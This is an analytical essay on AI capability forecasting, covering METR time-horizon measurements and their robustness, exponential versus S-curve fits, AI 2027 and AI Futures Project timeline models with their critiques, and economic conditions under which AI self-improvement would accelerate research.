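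Other choices matter too. METR reran the calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 in several ways:

| Change to the calculation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| No change | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 hours |
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7.2 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | About 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human times | About 8 hours, perhaps 5 to 12 |

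The 9-hour result looks absurd because better performance lowers the score. This happens because the model's occasional failures on easy tasks make the logistic curve shallow. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. If METR overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, the line on a logarithmic chart would be too high, but its slope would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the calculation treats the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. No one has yet tested whether stronger people tended to attempt the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the slope.

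Nguyen and Fithian raised a different problem in October 2026. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and let the data decide. In place of the logarithm of human time, they used a flexible curve shared by all the systems:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α_j − βf(log₂ t)

The term α_j is the ability of system j, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was only slightly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The new curve beat the standard method on all 12 measures used to test predictions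 on groups of tasks held out of the fit.

This is a good reason not to treat equal multiples as equal gains, but it only slightly weakens the evidence for the trend. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth. The correction mostly affects older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods nearly agree for the strongest systems. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted estimated ability instead of time, and rescaled it to fit METR's chart, the two series were almost identical. Longer tasks are a bigger worry. Between a week and a month of human time, difficulty might flatten again or rise much more steeply, and we can't tell which from the present tasks.

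Whether the growth looks exponential depends on the scale. Time horizons grow exponentially when measured in hours, but the same results rise by roughly equal steps each year on the ability scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. If that's right, the data can show that time horizons grow exponentially, but not that ability does.

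### Exponential or S-curve?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit an S-curve better than an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the last from November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. They concluded that AI might plateau soon, but said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile rather than to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

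The ceiling of their S-curve can still be estimated, because a curve of this type reaches exactly half its final height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the curve passes close to the data, so the ceiling can't be much above five hours. Within weeks METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon is about 12 hours after a later correction, or 7 hours on the private tasks alone. METR had changed its task set in the meantime, so the comparison isn't exact, but the simple S-curve had already failed.

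Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model in which progress is the product of two S-curves, one for basic language ability and one for reasoning. They estimated that the inflection point for reasoning would come in June 2026. METR's old series stopped before then, so it can't test this model directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's newer results still show some abilities growing exponentially. That is evidence against a plateau so far, but growth slows gradually after an inflection point, and a few months of results aren't enough to rule one out.

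The simple S-curve looked convincing partly because it was fitted by minimising the squared error in minutes. If the curve is 20% off, the error is 24 seconds for a model with a 2-minute horizon and 24 minutes for a model with a 2-hour horizon. After squaring, the second error counts 3,600 times as much as the first. The last few models therefore determined the shape of the curve. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 20% error the same weight at every horizon length.

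There is a more general reason why early data rarely settle this kind of argument. An S-curve with ceiling K, growth rate k and inflection point t₀ has the formula

h = K/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Long before its inflection point t₀, an S-curve with ceiling K is almost the same as the exponential Ke^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the S-curve's value h by the exponential gives 1 − h/K, so an S-curve at 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential. METR's estimates for single models are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and the two curves don't differ by a factor of two until h reaches half of K, at the inflection point. A long run of models could reveal the slowdown somewhat sooner, but not while h is a few per cent of K.

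The ceiling is just as hard to estimate. Raising it 1,000-fold and moving the inflection point ten doublings later (40 months, at four months per doubling) leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. METR says it doesn't fit an S-curve for a similar reason, because tiny differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to trust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

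### What happened after May 2026

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The model was the last entry in the old series. By August METR still hadn't published horizons for newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

The test had almost no tasks left that were hard enough for the models. No task took a person more than 30 hours, and few came close. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the point where its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond the data and has to be extrapolated from the logistic curve. The result then depends on a handful of long tasks and on the slope of the curve, which is why failures on 15-minute tasks could move Opus 4.6's horizon by three hours. A flat line of newer models at the top of this chart would have shown that the test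 had reached its limit, but not whether AI had.

Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. At the recent pace of progress, those tasks would become too easy for models within a year or so.

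METR published a replacement task set on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research, and warned in their full title that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reported that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The times humans need for the longer tasks are estimates, so the problem with expert values remains.

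There is therefore no single agreed measure of what the newest models can do. METR's new tasks cover long technical work, and Epoch AI can keep extending the ECI as long as someone writes harder benchmarks. AI companies have also begun publishing how often their systems succeed at tasks their own staff need done.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's original tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with all the information needed, and a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning needs the same kind of automatic check, so companies can train models most effectively on work that resembles the tests. Models could therefore improve faster on the tests than on other work.

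Several results support this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* noted that in METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. That figure comes from older models and is out of date, but the gap hasn't closed. In March 2026, METR asked open-source maintainers to review code that AI agents had written for a popular benchmark. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected about half of it, though all of it had passed the automatic tests. In the November evaluation, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America reported that the researchers found none of them useful, and that the models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

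The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models, a large difference that an average time horizon hides.

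In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared company data with time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. His numbers imply internal 80% horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam's ratios are weaker evidence than they appear. He compared the companies' figures with extrapolations rather than with METR's measurements, and 80% horizons are sensitive to failures that have little to do with task length. If some of the real tasks were impossible or badly described, no system could reach 80% on them. Completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of between two and three hours, which is still far below 12 hours, even though OpenAI's agents were newer than Opus 4.6. Even if half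 of Naam's gap comes from his method, a forecaster who treats a 12-hour test result as 12 hours of ordinary research work will greatly overestimate what AI can do.

A capability trend is good evidence about future performance on the kind of tasks used to measure it. If time horizons have doubled every four months for two years, it's reasonable to expect AI systems to complete considerably longer software tasks in another year, provided the instructions are clear and a program can check the result. Time horizons for open-ended work are probably growing too, but they are much shorter, and their growth rate is poorly known. Forecast A concerns every job that a person can do on a laptop, including choosing which problem to work on and persuading colleagues to help. To support it, a forecaster would need success rates on a random sample of such work, measured over several generations of models.

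## How does a trend become a date?

A forecaster who trusts a trend still needs four things to get a date from it: a starting value, a growth rate, a curve shape and a threshold. For a time horizon that grows exponentially, they combine like this:

wait = D × log₂(H*/H₀)

The wait until a trend reaches a threshold is D × log₂(H*/H₀), where H₀ is today's time horizon, H* is the threshold and D is the doubling time. This formula assumes exponential growth, and a different growth shape would need a different formula. Because the threshold is inside the logarithm, doubling it adds only one doubling time to the wait, whereas doubling D doubles the wait.

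Past measurements are a good guide to the starting value, a fair guide to the growth rate, and a poor guide to the shape of the curve beyond the last data point. They are no guide to the threshold. For example, METR can measure the length of tasks that an AI completes half the time, but not how long those tasks would have to be before a company could do without its programmers.

### A worked example

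A forecast can start from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR thought its old tasks could measure reliably. For the growth rate, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, compared with 7 months in METR's original estimate, which went back to 2019. Possible thresholds include a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) and a year (about 2,000 hours).

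| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 3.4 | 1 year (spring 2027) | 2 years (spring 2028) |
| One work-year | 7.0 | 2 years (spring 2028) | 4 years (spring 2030) |

The dates differ by three years, although none of the assumptions is extreme. Both growth rates come from the same series of measurements, so choosing between them means deciding which years of data to use.

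The starting value is uncertain too. Errors of a factor of two are common in METR's estimates, and an error that size is one doubling, so it moves each date in the table by 3.5 or 7 months. Some estimates are much less certain. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are 3.5 doublings apart, so they give dates one year apart at the fast rate and two years apart at the slow one. Choosing a work-year instead of a work-month moves the date by about as much.

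The threshold and the starting value also have to refer to the same kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a 50% horizon of years to decades for the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. If that's right, AI has already passed both thresholds in the table for such tasks. But OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks suggested a horizon of two to three hours. Starting from 2.5 hours instead of 16 adds 2.7 doublings, or 9 to 19 months.

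The threshold is the largest source of uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, extrapolates 80% time horizons to predict when AI will take over programming. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo asks whether the required horizon is one month or 100 years. A 100-year horizon is 1,200 times as long as a one-month horizon, or 10.2 doublings, so the choice between them moves the predicted date by three years at the fast rate and six at the slow one. No measurement so far rules out either threshold.

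### Thresholds from brains and from text

Before forecasters had time horizons to extrapolate, they usually set the threshold in units of compute. The roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg asked when a computer would perform as many operations per second as a human brain. Moravec answered 2010 in 1988 and revised the date to 2040 in 1999.

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report asked instead how much compute it would take to train a system with the abilities of a brain. It used six anchors:

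- Everything one brain computes between birth and adulthood.
- Everything that nervous systems computed in the course of evolution.
- The training of a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- The training of a brain-sized neural network, in three versions that differ in how long the network has to act before it learns whether it did well.

The lowest anchor is the amount of computation a brain does while growing up. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and growing up takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years), the total is 10²⁴ operations. The evolution anchor came to about 10⁴¹. Including the uncertainty around each anchor, the full range covered more than 20 orders of magnitude. Even if effective compute grows twelvefold a year, getting from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ takes about 16 years.

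Cotra assigned each anchor a weight, added an estimate of algorithmic progress and got a median date of 2050. The main objection is that brains and AI systems use compute so differently that a brain's compute may be a poor guide to what an AI system needs, just as a pigeon's energy use is a poor guide to how much fuel an airliner needs. Because the anchors disagree by 17 orders of magnitude, the date depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra had to choose by judgement. It also depends heavily on the growth rate. Davidson's takeoff model took its compute threshold from the same method and originally gave 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model for the faster growth in compute and algorithms since then brings that date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

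Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, got its threshold from scaling laws instead. Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to work out whether a person or a model wrote it. The part of a model's prediction error that more training could remove, L − E in the scaling law, is also the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge. To go from even odds to 90% confidence, the judge needs evidence of ln 9, or about 2.2. The number of tokens needed is therefore roughly

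k = 2.2/(L − E)

If the removable error, L − E, is 0.02, the judge needs about 110 tokens, less than a page, to tell the model's text from a person's. A better model has a smaller removable error, so the judge needs more text. Epoch AI reasoned that a model whose text passes as a researcher's for the length of a scientific paper could do the researcher's work. It also allowed for human judges needing more text than an ideal judge.

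In the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the removable error falls as C^(−0.15), where C is compute, so the length of convincing text, k, grows as C^0.15. Making that text ten times longer takes about three million times as much compute. A forecaster who requires a convincing paper rather than a convincing page therefore gets a much later date.

The main objection to this approach is that a model doesn't have to write like a person to do a person's job. A judge might instantly recognise a model's proofs by their style, even though the proofs are correct. Epoch AI therefore presented its result as an upper limit on the compute required. An upper limit is useful against someone who thinks the threshold is unreachable, but it doesn't show how much sooner the event might come. The argument also assumes that training consists of imitating text, which isn't true of reinforcement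 learning.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The AI 2027 scenario came with a timelines model whose main forecasters were Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. The model predicted when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do all the programming of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. In the simpler of the model's two versions, the 80% time horizon started at 15 minutes in early 2025 and took 4.5 months to double the first time. Jurkovic set the threshold for a superhuman coder at 1.5 months of work, and Lifland set it at 10 years.

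The forecasters gave an exponential curve a little under half of the probability. They gave about the same to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T, the total time for all the doublings is

S = T + 0.9T + 0.81T + 0.729T + …

Everything after the first term is 0.9 times the whole series, so S = T + 0.9S, and S = 10T. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten times the length of the first one, here 45 months. The first n doublings take 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ). In terms of time t, the horizon is

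H = H₀(1 − t/10T)^(−6.6)

which goes to infinity as t approaches 10T. The table shows how much this matters. It leaves out two further parts of the model, the speed-up from AI's own help and the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap.

| Start and threshold | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
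| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

The trend reaches Lifland's threshold 28 months after Jurkovic's if the doubling time is constant, but only 8 months after it on the accelerating curve. Two forecasters who both use the accelerating curve can therefore disagree 80-fold about the threshold and still get similar dates, because the shape of the curve largely determines the date.

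### titotal's critique and the replies

The last row of the table comes from an objection publicised in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025) by titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist who worked through the model's code. The accelerating curve reaches infinity on a date that depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% figure, not on how capable AI is today. A Reddit user had tested this by starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

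The AI 2027 team replied that the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, since a 15-nanosecond horizon on the same curve would go with a doubling time of about 16 years. But it doesn't make the date any better supported, because the date still depends on each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, a figure for which the original model allowed no uncertainty. At 8%, the horizon would become infinite after 56 months instead of 45, and at 15%, after 30.

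titotal also asked why the curve should have this shape at all. The forecasters' strongest argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, since there would be no length at which it fails more than half the time. If such an AI can be built with a finite amount of compute, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. titotal replied that even a thousand-year horizon would be an extraordinary ability, and that an infinite one makes little sense.

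The forecasters have the stronger argument about infinity, provided that a time horizon measures AI against people rather than against absolute difficulty. But their argument only shows that the curve eventually bends upwards, not that the bend has begun or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland's own intuition was that most of the acceleration would come at horizons of weeks to months, far beyond those of AI systems in 2025.

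The data available in 2025 couldn't settle the matter. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. One was the accelerating curve and the other was a different curve that also grows faster than an exponential. They fitted almost equally well, but the first reached infinity by 2030 while the second reached a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they would cross the forecasters' thresholds:

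| Curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with AI's own help | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| titotal's alternative curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | Never | Never |

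The AI 2027 team said it agreed with this part of the critique. No superhuman coder arrived in mid-2026, so the two fastest curves have already proved wrong when used with Jurkovic's threshold.

Other criticisms concerned gaps between the text and the code. The more complex version of the model was supposed to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. titotal found that the simulation never used the fit. It used dates the forecasters had entered themselves for when AI would reach the top score, and these differed a good deal from the fitted ones. The team replied that the fit had informed those dates and that the write-up had listed them, which titotal acknowledged in a correction. The team agreed that the write-up had been unclear and changed it.

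A widely shared graph was a more serious problem. Its smooth curve was labelled as AI 2027's path but didn't come from the model. The curve assumed that each doubling gets 15% easier, while the model used 10%. Kokotajlo and the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander had compared new AI systems with the curve and presented the match as weak evidence for the forecast. Lifland agreed that the graph didn't represent the model, and the team later found that a bug had also distorted it. In their defence, the curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical path, so using the model's path would have made the new results look more favourable.

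titotal's most useful finding came from running the model backwards. The model included a speed-up from AI's help with research, set at about 1.1 in early 2025. For 2022 it implied a factor of roughly 0.6, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. The team traced this to a programming error, and correcting it moved the median date about nine months later.

Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, together with a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median for the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team kept the accelerating curve and concluded that it should have given that curve more weight.

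### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025, has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers. In the second, AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. The third covers what happens once AI does all the research.

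In the new model, time horizons grow with effective compute rather than with calendar time. A shortage of chips or researchers therefore delays the date, and help from AI brings it forward. The forecasters run the model many times, each time drawing the parameters at random from ranges they chose. Some ranges are based on data, but the AI Futures Project describes the rest as "intuitive guesses".

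For the superhuman coder, Lifland's central settings gave January 2027 in the old model, on the accelerating curve, and December 2031 in the new one. The project broke down the five-year difference:

| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI's help before the superhuman coder | 2 years later |
| New estimates for various parameters | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year later |
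| Compute for experiments counted as an input to research | 1 year later |

Part of the first change came from correcting a basic mistake. The old model assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, so doubling the speed of research would double the speed of progress for ever. Slower-than-expected growth in time horizons accounted for only about 0.6 of the five years, and changes in the forecasters' modelling accounted for the other four or so. The new model gave a 9% chance of a superhuman coder before the old model's median date. It is an improvement, but the date moved so far with so little new data that the old date must have been less well founded than its probability chart suggested.

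Kokotajlo also reported that, with the other settings unchanged, the model's median date for the automated coder was around 2029 with an accelerating curve and 2034 with a plain exponential. If the exponential doubles every four months, as time horizons had done recently, the median is 2030. Of the changes that the project reported one at a time, the shape of the curve therefore moves the date most, by about five years, followed by the doubling time, which moves it by four. The threshold could matter just as much on an exponential curve if it might be anywhere from a month to a century.

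### How the dates moved in 2026

The project revised its forecasts several times in the following year. These are the forecasters' median dates for the automated coder, after adjusting the model's output by judgement:

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives two main reasons for the April change. Both forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, because new models had kept up the faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold from a three-year horizon to a one-year horizon, citing the "impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

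Claude Opus 4.6 led Kokotajlo to raise the trend and lower the threshold to one year, and both changes brought his date forward. The change to the trend follows from measurements. The change to the threshold is harder to check, because no test showed that one year would be enough. With a four-month doubling time, the lower threshold brings the date forward by about six months.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had become dissatisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they named two "huge weaknesses" of the method: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. They added two other ways to set the threshold. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, their favourite, extrapolates the uplift that programmers get from AI.

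The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, which gives

wait = D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo put present uplift U₀ at 2, the doubling time D at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder U* at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. These take 21 months and give a date of May 2028. The full model put U* at 32, which would delay the date by less than four months, so the threshold is no longer the main problem.

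The starting value, present uplift, is now the weak point. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible figure, based on a METR study, while Anthropic's staff reported 4. With the other numbers unchanged, 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030 and 4 gives September 2027. This is still progress, because researchers can run better studies of present uplift but can't measure a threshold that no AI has reached.

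All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is only a little encouraging, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and used the same model and compute forecast. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a possible unconscious bias towards existing views, and notes that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before choosing its parameters for the full one. Some of the remaining disagreement between the forecasters comes from outside the model. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of them guessed that the biggest difference from Kokotajlo, apart from the model's parameters, was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where coding agents were heading.

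The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was producing a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

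The forecasters got new dates from the old model by keeping only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date among these was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations, which don't use the full model, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

The simpler extrapolations deserve more weight than the filtered model. If the model gave less than a 4% chance to what METR estimates has happened, either something unlikely occurred or the model is wrong, and filtering assumes the model is right. It keeps the few simulations that reached the right speed in November and uses them to forecast 2027, even if they got there for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion. Their new dates also depend heavily on METR's estimate,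 and METR said anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would be unsurprising.

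## When would self-improvement speed up AI progress?

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates by years when it changed its estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research. Whether such a speed-up would keep growing by itself is a separate question. For decades people answered it by argument alone, but economists have now worked out what conditions continued growth would require and have tried to measure whether they hold.

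### Two arguments for an explosion

Good's 1965 argument starts from two premises and draws two conclusions, the second from the first:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

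The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave a more careful version. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
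3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He adds "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument to set aside disasters, deliberate prevention and a lack of interest in building such machines.

Chalmers also argues that if people designed the first AI+, and it is better at design than they are, it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to every machine after that.

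But each machine can design a better one without progress speeding up, or even going very far. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the next manages a 5% improvement, the next 2.5%, and so on. No machine in the series will ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Chalmers considers diminishing returns like these, and his argument assumes that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. That is a claim about how quickly AI research gets harder, so it needs evidence. His conclusion could also be true without any acceleration, since steady progress might lead from AI to AI++ over several decades.

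Another weakness of Good's definition is that it compares the machine only with individuals. AI companies employ thousands of people, and a machine could outperform each of them and still be worse at the job than the whole company. Chan and colleagues address this by estimating how many copies of an AI could work at once. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens each when given up to eight hours for a research task. That is enough for 20 million AI workers, give or take a factor of ten, assuming that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. If the estimate is roughly right, a machine that outperforms any individual could be copied enough times to outperform the whole company.

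### The condition for acceleration

Better AI makes progress accelerate only if the extra research it does outweighs the growing difficulty of further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues express this comparison as a formula using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. For example, if 1% more research effort speeds up progress by 0.8%, the elasticity is 0.8.

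In a simple version of their model, algorithmic efficiency A grows at the rate

g = R^λ/A^β

Here R is research effort, which combines staff, AI workers and computing power for experiments. The elasticity λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder progress gets as efficiency rises. Now suppose efficiency rises by 1%:

1. AI ability rises by a%, because the same training compute now gives a better model.
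2. Each 1% of ability raises research effort by b%, so effort rises by about ab%.
3. The extra effort speeds up progress by λab%.
4. The next improvements are harder to find, which slows progress by β%.

Progress speeds up overall if λab is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives

(λ/β) × b × a > 1

Self-improvement speeds up AI progress only if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI ability, and the response of ability to efficiency. If the product is below 1, progress slows down unless staff or hardware keeps growing.

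The return to research, λ/β, is the r introduced earlier. Researchers can estimate it without knowing λ or β separately. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, growing effort must have just offset growing difficulty. In that case, λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. This method fails if progress has already begun to speed up or slow down.

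### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues use the r of 1 calculated earlier, with efficiency and effort both tripling every year. For the response of ability to efficiency they use 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's ECI score. For the response of research effort, they take the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 ECI points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As ln 4/16 is about 0.09, each point raises research effort by about 9%. The product is

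1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.59

So a 1% gain in efficiency brings 0.59% more research effort, but it would have to bring 1% more to keep progress from slowing. To reach that threshold, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Over 16 points, that would have meant a nearly twelvefold uplift.

The 9% figure is the weakest of the three. Cunningham and colleagues think staff probably overestimated their uplift, and people's work is only one input to research, so the true figure could be well below 9%. The current figure could also be higher, because 9% is an average over 16 points and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Suppose uplift rose from 1 to 2 over the first 12 points and from 2 to 4 over the last four. The average would be the same, but the current figure would be (ln 2)/4, or 17% per point, above the threshold.

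The formula also leaves out money. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the total, though they expect it to work more slowly than software improvements.

The estimate of efficiency growth matters just as much. The tenfold estimate for the whole training process comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort still triples, r is ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the product rises to about 1.2. This reverses the conclusion, even though only the estimate has changed and not the AI systems.

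| Assumptions | Return to research | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and effort both triple each year | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold, effort triples | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold, effort triples | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold, effort 4.3-fold | 1.6 | 0.93 |
| Efficiency and effort both grow tenfold | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold, effort triples, uplift is 2 instead of 4 | 2.1 | 0.61 |

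For the same progress, faster growth in effort lowers the product because each unit of work achieved less. With efficiency growing tenfold, the product falls below 1 if effort grows more than about 3.8-fold a year.

Effort may well be growing that fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI grew 100-fold in six months. If such spending were a tenth of a company's research budget and grew 100-fold in a year, while everything else tripled, total effort would grow about 4.3-fold. A forecaster who uses a recent estimate of efficiency growth should therefore use a recent estimate of effort growth too, because pairing tenfold efficiency growth with the older threefold figure for effort probably overstates the strength of the loop.

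These numbers neither show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun nor rule one out. Companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI workers.

### If AI did all the research

The condition is simpler when AI does all the research. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort therefore grows in proportion to efficiency, so progress accelerates whenever r is above 1.

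Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three areas of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the estimate is 1.9, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 3.2. For computer vision, it is about 1.3, with a range from 0.7 to 2.1. The range for the third area starts even lower, at 0.4, so the data for two of the three areas are compatible with progress that fades out.

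Ho and Whitfill call the data and assumptions in this debate "shakier than most people realize". They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work helped. Compute was also growing throughout the period, and some improvements only work well at large scale, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from bigger computers, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training stage, which could make r too low. The estimates also measure how much cheaper AI has become to train, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much cheaper AI has become to use.

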